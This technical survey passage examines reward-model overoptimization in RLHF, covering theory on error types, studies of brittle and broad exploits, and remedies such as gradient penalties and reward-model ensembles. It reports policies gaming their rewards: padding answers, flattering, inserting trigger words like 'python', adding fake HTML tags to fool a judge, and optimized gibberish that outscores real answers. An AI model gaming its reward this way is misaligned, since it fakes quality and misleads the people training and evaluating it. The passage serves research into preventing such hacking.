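Overoptimization persists in newer models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as remarkably consistent across model sizes and training methods, including direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In Dai and colleagues' 2025 gold-model experiments, most of the algorithms overoptimized even without added noise. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL divergence grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even when the labels are perfect. All three gold-model studies used proxies with at most 4 billion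 parameters, so they do not show how large the effect is for much bigger reward models.

### What independent error predicts

In the earlier best-of-1,000 example, where quality and independent error had the same variance, the winner was worth half its score. Gao and colleagues derive the general rule. If true quality X and error Z are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, then a response with score s has an expected quality of

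E[X | score = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction is always positive, so a higher score means higher expected quality. The same rule holds approximately for any error distribution confined to a narrow range.

Optimization under a KL penalty leads to the same conclusion. When quality and error both have a variance of 1, the best policy at distance d gains 2d in score and d in true quality. With an error-free reward, it would gain about 1.41d in quality. Independent error of this type therefore lowers α but leaves β at zero, so the gold reward never falls as d increases.

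Because the gold reward did fall, at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Either the errors include extreme values more often than they would under a normal distribution, or they are related to the quality of the response. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization produces responses that differ from the proxy's training data and for which its scores no longer track quality.

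### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. It proves that some policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence. If true quality does not have a heavy tail, this policy is hardly better than the starting one.

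The policy achieves this by producing extreme errors slightly more often. Suppose the probability that a response scores above t is 1/t³, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses 1 percent of the time raises its average score by about 10 points or more, at a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that instead scores above a million on one response in 100,000 gets a similar gain at a KL divergence of 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 points would require a KL divergence of at least 50. A KL penalty therefore limits the damage from normally distributed errors but not from heavy-tailed ones.

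Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 chatbot responses. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores were also roughly normal, but the results for Starling were ambiguous. They then used a search algorithm to find strings that Starling scored highly. The best string was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of responses would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 while raising the average score by less than 0.03.

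Heavy tails are therefore probably not the usual cause of overoptimization. The evidence is limited, because the search covered only a tiny share of possible strings and the tests measured the distribution of scores rather than of errors. However, Kwa and colleagues think heavy-tailed errors are unlikely to produce light-tailed scores. They also say that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the public ones.

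### Errors related to quality

Kwa and colleagues instead attribute the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments to a relationship between error and quality. In one of their examples, errors cause overoptimization even though they are modest and average zero at every level of quality. True quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores responses perfectly if their quality is below −1 or above 1, but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the mediocre responses in between.

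Responses that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74, but those that score above 4 average only 0.32, because excellent responses are much rarer than mediocre ones with a large positive error. This can happen even if no individual error is extreme.

When an optimizer selects responses purely by score, errors unrelated to quality can cancel the gain from optimization, but they cannot lower average quality below its starting level, even if they are heavy-tailed. This is because raising a response's quality without changing its error never reduces its chance of selection. The television pun in the earlier best-of-n example was an error of this kind, and a larger search reduced the gain without eliminating it. A drop below the starting level is a sign of errors that favor bad responses, such as the reward for "python" that drove accuracy almost to zero in Egashira and colleagues'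 experiments.

### Responses that the data do not cover

A correct label shows which response is better but not why. If a rater picks a summary for its accuracy and it is also the longer one, the label fits a preference for length equally well. Other comparisons can distinguish the two preferences, but only if they include accurate short summaries or inaccurate long ones.

Optimization leads to responses for which such comparisons are scarce. Gao and colleagues' 90,000 training comparisons contained at most 180,000 responses. Best-of-60,000 sampling typically returns a response whose score is in the top 1 in 60,000 for its prompt, and the training data would contain only about three responses that extreme. Best-of-n still selects from the starting policy's own samples, whereas PPO can produce text which that policy would almost never write.

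*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy on the optimized policy's responses. Tests on held-out pairs from the original dataset do not measure this gap.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that a reward model can become accurate on average over its data while the policy optimized against it remains poor. They study rewards that are a weighted sum of k known features. With n comparisons, the average squared error in the score gaps of the training pairs shrinks roughly in proportion to k/n. This average can be small even when the weight on a feature that rarely differs within a pair is poorly estimated.

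Their counterexample is like the earlier one with three responses, in which one unlucky comparison misled the optimizer, except that the comparison now determines a feature's weight. Suppose that citing a made-up source subtracts 1 point and a polite closing adds 0.1. In all but one of the comparisons, both responses cite a made-up source and differ only in the closing.

If the remaining comparison happens to favor a made-up source, the highest-scoring policy always cites one. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected loss stays above 0.1 point no matter how many comparisons of polite closings the dataset contains.

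This failure depends on a wrong label as well as thin coverage, since a correct label on the rare pair would have given the weight on made-up sources the right sign. Without that pair, the model could fail even if every label were correct, because the data would contain no information about made-up sources. Training would leave their weight at its starting value, which might be positive.

Zhu and colleagues avoid the failure by subtracting a penalty from a policy's estimated value. The penalty is larger when the data contain less information about the features of the policy's responses. In their example, the policy's loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But the penalty also discourages good responses of kinds the data do not cover.

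### Reward models that agree only on familiar responses

If the data leave a feature's weight undetermined, several reward models can fit the comparisons equally well and still score new responses differently. Researchers call this underspecification. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured it by training reward models on the same human comparisons. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size.

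On new pairs from the original distribution, the models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 71.4 percent on Reddit summaries and 69.2 percent on helpfulness, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points. But at every size, two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners in best-of-16 sampling more than half the time.

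Some of those disagreements may be harmless, because two responses can be almost equally good. The differences in scores are stronger evidence of error. When one reward model selected the best of n responses, models from other pretraining runs scored its choices significantly lower than it did, and the gap remained with larger models. Models from the same pretraining run gave scores closer to the selecting model's, so they shared some of its errors. The models' rankings of the policy's responses also became less similar during reinforcement learning, especially under a weak KL penalty.

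All the models for a task learned from the same noisy human labels, so differences in the labels cannot explain why the models disagree. However, random differences in training may have led them to memorize different labeling mistakes. The comparison also misses any error that all 25 models share, so it understates the total error.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on new pairs are equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. This is compatible with Eisenstein and colleagues' results, because two reward models may be equally easy to exploit while overrating different responses.

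### Three sources of reward-model error

The total error of a reward model can be split exactly into three parts. Let r be the fitted score and r* the score that matches the mean preference. Let r₁ be the score that the same training would produce on the same pairs if every label gave the exact mean preference. Let r₂ be the best score that a network of the same design could produce with unlimited exact labels on every kind of response the policy might write. Then

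r − r* = (r − r₁) + (r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r*)

The difference r − r₁ is stored noise, caused by actual labels differing from the mean preference. The difference r₁ − r₂ is the error from thin coverage, and underspecification is one of its symptoms. The difference r₂ − r* is the error from patterns that no network of this design can represent. Heavy tails describe the size of errors, so they could occur in any of the three. Mistakes that most raters share appear in none of the differences, because those mistakes are already part of r*.

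Each remedy affects these errors differently:

| Remedy | Stored noise | Thin coverage | Limits of the model class |
|---|---|---|---|
| More labels per pair | Shrinks | No change | No change |
| More pairs of the same kind | Shrinks | Shrinks slowly | No change |
| New kinds of response | Depends on the new labels | Shrinks most | No change |
| Larger or different model | May grow or shrink | May shrink | Usually shrinks |

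More labels per pair bring the recorded choices closer to the mean preference but provide no information about other responses. More pairs of the same kind help with both noise and coverage. Since Gao and colleagues' labels contained no noise, the benefit of going from 2,000 to 8,000 comparisons must have come from coverage. But the benefit is small for extreme responses, because ten times as much data would raise the number of 1-in-60,000 responses in their training set only from about 3 to about 30.

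Adding new kinds of response can reduce the error from thin coverage much faster. Suppose that raters split evenly on pairs in which only one response has a certain feature. The standard error of the feature's fitted weight is then about 2/√m after m such comparisons. Adding 90 of these comparisons to a dataset that has 10 reduces the standard error from 0.63 to 0.20, but adding them to a dataset that has 10,000 reduces it by less than half a percent.

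In Liu and colleagues' general formula, the information a comparison adds about the weights is p(1 − p) times the square of the difference in features, where p is the probability that one response wins. An evenly matched pair is therefore about five times as informative as a pair that has the same difference in features but splits raters 95 to 5. Choosing pairs by this formula requires knowing which features matter, and a reward model may not represent the feature that a policy will later exploit.

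Collecting new comparisons from the partly optimized policy avoids having to guess. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of dividing training into k rounds and fitting a new reward model to fresh data in each. If α and β stay the same across rounds and the distances add up, the gold reward at distance d rises by β·d·log k. Their formula implies four rounds would quadruple both the highest gold reward and the distance at which it occurs. They did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. The fresh data would leave α unchanged and so would not remove the loss from independent error.

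No amount of data removes the limits of the model class, and new data can move the resulting errors to other responses. Suppose longer answers are better up to 300 words and worse beyond that, but a reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. If it is trained on short answers, it overrates very long ones. Adding very long answers to the data lowers the amount per word, so the model undervalues useful detail in short answers.

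In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell as the proxies grew, which is consistent with weaker limits in larger models. But larger pretrained models may also learn more from the same comparisons, so part of the improvement could have come from better generalization where the data was sparse. A single score also cannot represent raters who want different things. The experiments could not reveal this limit of real reward models because the gold model gave each response a single score, which a proxy of the same type could in principle match.

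## Whether the model's own errors are brittle exploits

According to the smoothing argument, a fixed reward model will contain narrow peaks that human raters would not have rewarded, and a policy will learn to exploit them. This prediction combines two claims. The error is the model's own, meaning that raters do not share it, and the exploit is brittle, meaning that a small change removes its advantage. Accounts of reward hacking (a policy's exploitation of a faulty reward) often merge these claims, but either can be true without the other.

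### Origin and breadth

An exploit is inherited if new raters would also prefer the bad response; otherwise, it is the model's own. By this definition, a memorized labeling mistake is the model's own error even though a rater made it first, because most other raters would not repeat it.

| | Brittle | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited from raters | A wrong answer that convinces raters in only one wording | Numbered lists where prose would do as well |
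| The model's own | An odd answer that one reward model ranks first and others do not | Unnecessary jargon |

Errors that are both inherited from raters and brittle are the least familiar kind. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many raters in a hurry would accept "The ball costs 10 cents." Fewer would accept "The ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs $1.10," which repeats the mistake but makes the wrong total easy to notice. Keeping live raters would not prevent this error, because a policy trained on their ratings would also learn the first wording.

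Three tests help classify exploits. Having new raters compare the high-scoring response with an ordinary one shows whether people also rate it higher. Rewording the response without changing its meaning shows whether the high score depends on the exact text. Scoring it with a separately trained reward model shows whether the error is specific to one network.

Each test can mislead. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons learn from the same rater mistakes and the same kinds of response, so they can agree on a wrong score. Fresh raters are noisy, and it takes about 400 comparisons to distinguish a 55 percent preference from an even split. Rewording a response may also make it slightly better or worse.

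### What the tests have found

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran the fresh-rater test on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, differing mainly in that feature. They compared the rankings from four reward models with the majority vote of three people.

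The preference for lists seems to be inherited from the training data. The models tested preferred the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of pairs. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had chosen the structured response 65.5 percent of the time when the other one had no structure. The increase from 65.5 to 89.5 percent is not by itself a sign of error, because a reward model that reproduced a 65.5 percent preference exactly on every pair would score the list higher every time.

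The reward models seem to make errors of their own on jargon and vagueness. On these features, they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Noisy votes can push disagreement toward 50 percent but not beyond it, so they can't explain this result alone. Noise probably explains part of the 39.4 percent disagreement rate across all five features. If each rater picks the more popular version 65 percent of the time, a majority of three picks the less popular version 28 percent of the time, and even a perfect reward model would disagree with that majority that often.

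The training data suggest why the reward model favored jargon. When only one response contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time, perhaps because experts use technical terms and also give better answers. Even if every label was right, the reward model could have been unable to separate jargon from quality. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature lost, the model's disagreement with people fell by 17.1 points for jargon and 22.8 points for vagueness, as one would expect if the original data had too few such pairs.

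Lambert's textbook traces flattery, verbosity and formatting habits to the people who supply the labels. It treats flattery as the harder problem because raters' instructions usually don't mention their tendency to favor answers that agree with them. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results partly support the claim that flattery comes from raters, since their reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did. But chatbots acting as judges chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. The same exploit can therefore come from the raters in one scoring system and from the model itself in another.

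*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compares how ten highly ranked public reward models score more than 7,000 things, people and concepts as answers to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" Five models gave their highest score to "Unconditional love," one to "Sports bra," and another to the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach."

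On average, two of the models put about 78 percent of item pairs in the same order. A model and a public ranking by 12,515 internet users agreed on about 65 percent. The comparison with the public ranking is a rough version of the fresh-rater test, since the users saw pictures and were not judging a chatbot's answers. "Sports bra" is a good candidate for an error that is both brittle and the model's own, because it no longer ranks first when another model does the scoring.

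The same study found a broad error that comes from the model itself. Many of the reward models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English, even after Christian and colleagues allowed for how positive each word was. They suspect this tendency comes from pretraining, where a language model learns to predict common words.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and changed the prompt and both responses in ways that should not affect which response is better. A reward model they trained in the ordinary way ranked 93.6 percent of the easier chat pairs correctly before the changes. Paraphrasing lowered its accuracy by 5 points on those pairs and by 12 points on safety questions. The full set of 28 changes, which included typos and misleading comments in computer code, lowered accuracy by 9 to 21 points,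 depending on the subject.

The models are therefore brittle even on ordinary text, although most rankings stayed the same after a paraphrase. These figures may understate what an optimizer could gain, because Wu and colleagues did not search for the wording that would cause each model's largest errors. They expect a targeted search to degrade performance more.

Newer systems that judge video show the same weakness, sometimes more severely. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score videos of a robot on how well it followed an instruction. When the instruction was reworded to describe the goal instead of the action, or the reverse, the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout switched between failure and success on more than half of the recordings. Models trained specifically to give rewards were much more consistent. A robot's policy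 cannot change the wording of its instructions, so this is evidence of brittle scores but not of brittle exploits.

An exploit can be easy to break in a single response and still work across many prompts, and an optimizer benefits from that breadth. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, right answers always appear in a box and wrong ones always follow a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95 percent to 73 percent in one case. Removing the box is a tiny edit, but a policy could put a box around every answer it writes. Similarly, in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, deleting the word "python" removed the reward, but the policy could add the word to any response.

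### Near-identical responses with different scores

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, and they define sharpness precisely. Take two responses a₁ and a₂ that the policy might write to prompt x. The pair is sharp if the responses lie within a small distance δ of each other but their scores differ by more than K:

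‖a₁ − a₂‖ ≤ δ and |r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂)| > K

If true quality changes by at most L points per unit of distance, two responses a distance δ apart differ in quality by at most Lδ. If their scores differ by K, and K is larger than Lδ, the gap between the scores must be wrong.

Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the reward model's error. Let P be the probability that two responses sampled from the policy form a sharp pair. Then the reward model's average loss on the policy's responses exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

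2 · ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² · P

On a sharp pair, raters prefer either response with probability at most σ(Lδ), while the reward model predicts a probability above σ(K) for the one it scores higher. Predicting a probability q when the truth is p adds at least 2(p − q)² to the expected loss. If K is 2 and Lδ is 0.2, for example, raters would prefer either response at most 55 percent of the time, but the reward model would predict more than 88 percent for one of them. If a tenth of all pairs are sharp, the added loss is at least 0.022. A model that predicts 50 percent for every pair has a loss of 0.693, so this guaranteed increase is small.

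By this bound, sharp pairs prove that the reward model is inaccurate, but a reward model without them can still be badly wrong. Suppose it adds a hundredth of a point for every extra word. One more word hardly changes the score, so this error creates no sharp pairs, yet a policy can gain 5 points by adding 500 useless words.

A second result connects sharp pairs to the policy's weights. If small changes to the weights would barely lower the average score, the policy is at a flat maximum, and under certain assumptions it will rarely produce sharp pairs. Ackermann and colleagues therefore train the policy to maximize

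J − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the policy's average score, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This method, gradient regularization, steers the policy away from places where its score changes steeply. Unlike a KL penalty, it does not hold the policy near its starting point.

The proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space, that the policy samples them from a normal distribution of fixed width, and that the reward model's slope changes gradually. Language models instead choose discrete words, and the variety of their output usually changes during training.

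Measuring distance between texts is also difficult. Adding the word "not" changes only a few letters but can make a correct answer false, so true quality can differ sharply between nearly identical texts. A distance based on meaning would place those two answers far apart, and Ackermann and colleagues suggest using a language model's internal representation to measure it. They concede that the assumption may still fail in mathematics, where arguably only one answer in a specific format deserves any reward.

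### Gradient norms and collapsing accuracy

Because the theory doesn't strictly apply to language models, Ackermann and colleagues support their case largely with experiments. In one, they trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A judge model with 1.5 billion parameters was given the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5.

Without any penalty, the judge's ratings rose sharply while the policy's real accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The policy had begun filling its responses with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which made the judge misgrade them. The gradient's norm (its length) increased when the exploit appeared.

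A rising gradient norm does not show that the policy has found a narrow peak, however. Suppose that a trick adds b points wherever it appears, that the policy uses it in a fraction p of its responses, and that a single weight controls the log odds of using it. The slope of the average score with respect to that weight is

b · p(1 − p)

For a trick worth 5 points, the slope is 0.05 when 1 percent of responses contain it, 1.25 when half do, and 0.05 again when 99 percent do. The slope is largest while the policy is adopting the trick, whether the trick is a specific sentence or a general habit of writing long answers, and it would rise in the same way for a useful new skill.

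The same formula shows why flatness can mislead. Once nearly every response contains the trick, the gradient almost vanishes and the policy is at a flat but wrong maximum. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favor such maxima, but say they know of no reward that has one. Egashira and colleagues' checker, which accepted any answer containing "Certainly", appears to be such a reward, because learning stopped once every response contained the word.

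A second experiment links the gradient norm more directly to the reward model's accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using a gold reward model in place of people. They applied a KL penalty but periodically reset its reference point to the current policy. The gradient norm jumped after each reset. As it then fell, the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's loss on the policy's own summaries fell too. With resets, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 62.2 percent under an ordinary KL penalty. Weakening the KL penalty instead did not produce the same improvement.

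The explicit gradient penalty also performed well. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K and win rates against reference answers on general chatbot requests. In the chat experiments, GPT-4.1 nano provided both the preference labels and the final judgments.

| Task and size of policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with a model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
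| GSM8K with a model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K with a program as checker, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K with a program as checker, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Chat with a reward model, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Chat with a reward model, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Chat with a reward model, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |

The gradient penalty helped most when the judge was easy for the policy to exploit. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy ended with an accuracy of 1.9 percent without a penalty, far below its starting point, but reached 67.8 percent with the gradient penalty. In the chat experiments, too, the penalty helped most when the reward model was weak.

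But the penalty raised accuracy even when a program checked the answers and could not mark a wrong one as correct. Ackermann and colleagues explain that the program also gave points for formatting, and that the policy trained without the penalty concentrated on those easier points. Concentrating on formatting is a broad habit rather than a narrow peak in a faulty reward. The penalty's success therefore shows that it makes training more reliable, but not how many of the exploits it prevented were brittle.

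### Gibberish that outscores good answers

The clearest evidence that reward models have errors of their own comes from a search for text that no person would reward. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, optimized nonsense against two public reward models, using only the scores the models returned. One of the two was ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test. Two versions of the search gave these average scores over 100 prompts:

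| Text | Top-ranked reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Optimized gibberish, first version | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Optimized gibberish, second version | 43.8 | 14.8 |

The gibberish mixed repeated fragments of several languages with scraps of computer code. In the second version of the search, all 800 outputs outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt on the top-ranked reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 26-point lead means a rater would choose the gibberish almost every time. Any reader would recognize it as gibberish, so the error comes from the reward model rather than the raters.

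Random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers, so the reward models overrate particular patterns that random sampling almost never produces, rather than everything unfamiliar. This also makes it less reassuring that the best string Kwa and colleagues found in their earlier search offered an optimizer very little gain.

It is less clear whether these patterns are isolated peaks. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight outputs for each prompt, and in the second version of the search the worst of the eight averaged 42.8 and the best 44.5, both high scores. If a high score had depended on one exact string, small differences between outputs should have produced some failures. But a converged policy may write almost the same thing every time, and eight near copies would score alike even on a narrow peak.

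The course of training suggests that scores rise gradually toward the peak. At the start, 1.1 percent of outputs already beat GPT-5's answers, and this share grew to 100 percent as training continued. An optimizer that learns from samples needs intermediate outputs that score somewhat better than the rest, so it could not have climbed toward an isolated peak surrounded by uniformly low scores.

Another result, however, shows that the exploit is brittle in at least one respect. Zhang and colleagues cut the outputs of the first version short and scored what remained. The average score was above 30 with all 2,048 tokens but about 7 with only the first 1,792, so removing the last eighth of the text erased most of the score.

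Paraphrasing cannot show whether these errors are brittle, because gibberish has no meaning to preserve. Replacing a few random tokens would better test whether similar text also fools the model. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search against each reward model, so their results show that both can be fooled, but not that the same text fools both. Scoring each set of outputs with the other model would show whether the two share the weakness.

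### What ordinary training exploits

Zhang and colleagues designed their search to leave natural language and applied no KL penalty. Ordinary training starts from a policy that writes fluent text, and a KL penalty greatly reduces the net reward for gibberish. Even if the starting policy gave each successive token of a 2,048-token string a probability of one half, a policy that always writes that string would have a KL divergence of about 1,420 from it. If β is 0.05 and applies to the raw scores, the penalty is 71 points, far more than the 26 that the gibberish gains over GPT-5's answers. Training with no penalty, or a much weaker one, removes this barrier.

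The hacks researchers report from ordinary training are mostly readable and broad. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the most common form of reward hacking exploits surface features such as length, flattery, politeness and formatting. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds emojis and certain short phrases, and attributes the problem to a reward model that stays fixed while the policy's responses change.

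Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe repetitive and excessively cautious replies as typical results of training for too long. They used GPT-4 to identify hacked responses, then located them in the internal representation of a reward model they had designed. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses were clear outliers relative to the starting policy's responses. This result is as consistent with a general shift in style as with narrow peaks, because outliers can still occupy a wide region.

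*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* looked for both kinds of exploit at once.

The 2026 paper used GPT-4o to rate batches of responses for unnatural text, such as repeated tokens and strange punctuation, and for formulaic style. Policies based on Llama models rarely produced unnatural text but often used stock phrases, such as opening with "Certainly" and ending with an offer of more information. Nearly all responses from the smallest Qwen policy opened with "Unfortunately." Many of those responses were truthful, so the opening was a stock phrase that earned reward regardless of what followed.

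Policies trained against chatbots as judges behave similarly. *RLAR* (2026) reports that policies trained with GPT-5 as judge wrote responses about 30 percent longer than policies whose rewards came partly from fixed rules. Policies trained against three ordinary reward models scored zero on GSM8K because they put every answer in the format that a different mathematics test required. The zero is due to the wrong format and is little evidence about their arithmetic, but it shows that a policy can apply one habit to every prompt.

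*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that policies trained to imitate people in conversation learned to fool a 3-billion-parameter judge by writing very long replies, repeating details of the conversation and being excessively polite. These tricks all worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was not used in training. They were broad enough to work in many conversations, but their success depended partly on the small judge.

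These reports probably undercount brittle exploits. Researchers notice a pattern that appears in thousands of responses more easily than a thousand oddities that appear once each, and a summary of common patterns leaves the oddities out. Still, unnatural text was rare in the Llama policies, and it should have been common if policies mainly exploited narrow peaks.

### Why policies seldom find narrow peaks

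A policy trained by policy gradient learns only from responses it samples, so it can't learn to exploit a brittle error in the reward model until it samples a response that triggers the error. Suppose the reward model gives 5 extra points for one exact sentence, and the starting policy writes that sentence once in a billion responses. A run of two million episodes would have a 0.2 percent chance of including it. An opening compliment that appears in 1 in 50 responses would turn up about 40,000 times in the same run, and the policy would learn to use it even if the bonus were small.

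The training objective gives no such protection. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the best possible policy would multiply the odds of the rare sentence by e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, and would write almost nothing else. Any bonus above about 2.1 points would make the sentence dominate. The policy misses the sentence only because its search is limited, and a run a thousand times as long would have about an 86 percent chance of finding it.

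Even a peak within reach has little influence while the policy's responses vary widely, because sampling averages the score across them. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a peak a tenth of a standard deviation wide contributed only 4 percent of its height. If the policy's spread shrinks to a tenth of its original size, the peak contributes 38 percent, and if it shrinks to a fortieth, 95 percent.

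A step in Ackermann and colleagues' proof expresses the same idea as an inequality. Let f be the reward model's score, f̄ the average of that score over the policy's samples around a central response c, and Z the random difference between a sample and c. If the slope of f changes by at most M per unit of distance, then

‖∇f(c)‖ ≤ ‖∇f̄(c)‖ + M · E‖Z‖

The policy responds to the slope of f̄, the smoothed score. When the policy's samples vary widely, the last term is large, and the reward model can be steep at c even though the smoothed score is flat. As the samples become more alike, the last term shrinks toward zero and the policy responds to the reward model's raw slope, including the slope of any narrow peak where the samples lie.

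But concentration also makes a policy less likely to find peaks far from the style it has settled on, because the policy samples fewer unusual responses. The peaks that grow more dangerous late in training are those close to what the policy already writes, such as a slight variation on a stock opening that the reward model happens to overrate.

Best-of-n sampling does not do this averaging, so one sample on a narrow peak is enough to win, even if its close variants would have scored badly. The only protection is that such samples are rare, and this protection weakens as n grows, as it did for the television pun.

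## Ways of putting the averaging back

A developer who can't have people rate every response can still average over something else, such as several reward models, several sets of network weights or repeated verdicts from a judge. Averaging cancels only errors that differ among the things averaged. If k reward models make errors with variance 1, and the errors of any two models have correlation c, the error in their average score has variance

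c + (1 − c)/k

Averaging five models with independent errors (c = 0) leaves an error variance of 0.2. At c = 0.6, it leaves 0.68, and adding more models cannot bring the variance below 0.6. In the earlier search through 1,000 responses, where quality and error had equal variance, the highest-scoring response had a quality of about 2.3, and the best response had a quality of about 3.2. Averaging five models would raise the quality of the highest-scoring response to about 3.0 if their errors were independent, but only to 2.5 if c were 0.6.

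If a rater's error is defined as their departure from the mean preference, randomly chosen raters have uncorrelated errors, so averaging enough of them removes nearly all of the error. Reward models fitted to the same comparisons are much more alike, so averaging them removes less of their error.

### Combining several reward models

The most direct remedy is an ensemble, a set of reward models whose scores the developer combines. Coste and colleagues tried three rules for combining scores in five-model ensembles: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

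Suppose one of the five models adds 10 points for a meaningless phrase and the others add nothing. The mean rises by 2 points and the lowest score doesn't rise. The variance is 16, so with λ = 0.5 the third rule lowers the combined score by 6 points. The third rule is weaker against small errors, because a bonus below 2.5 points in one model still raises the combined score slightly.

Only the mean averages scores in the way the smoothing argument requires. The other two rules lower a response's score when the models disagree, which is a mistake when one model wrongly underrates a good response. They also need scores with a common zero point, which ordinary fitting does not provide. Without one, a model that scored every response ten points below the others would always supply the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small training penalty that kept the sum of the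 two scores in each pair close to zero.

In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with 25 percent of the labels wrong. Part of that difference may arise because noise lowers the single models' reward, so the same absolute gain is a larger percentage. The plain mean led to overoptimization only with noisy labels, and the two cautious rules did not in either case.

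The noise made the five models disagree more from the start. When PPO maximized their mean score, the variance among them grew about 2.5-fold, compared with about 20 percent under the variance penalty. The policy evidently moved toward responses that only some of the models overrated.

An ensemble like this cancels only part of the stored label noise. All five models learned from the same wrong labels, so if they all memorize the same one, all five scores contain the error and no combining rule removes it. The ensemble can cancel the part that depends on chance in training, such as how much a memorized label affects the scores of similar responses. Giving each model different comparisons would make the stored errors more independent, but Coste and colleagues gave every model the full dataset because models trained on less data perform worse.

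Ensembles can do more about thin coverage, because chance in training affects scores more where there is little or no data. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) built a small example with perfect labels. It had eight prompts and eight responses, with one right response for each prompt. For each prompt, the annotator compared the right response with two random others, which left five responses without any comparison. The reward model scored many responses inaccurately, and a policy trained against it was far from optimal.

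Yan and colleagues then trained three more reward models with different random seeds. They maximized a mixture of the policy's reward under the original model and its reward under whichever model in the set rated it lowest. With this objective, the policy learned the right responses. If each of four models independently had a 30 percent chance of overrating an untested response, all four would overrate it less than 1 percent of the time. But that calculation assumes the models' errors are independent, which is much easier to achieve with a table of 64 scores than with language models that share most of their training.

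### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much independence reward models gain from different random seeds. They compared ensembles whose five members came from separate pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, policies using the separately pretrained ensemble beat the starting policy 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3 percent for the average single model.

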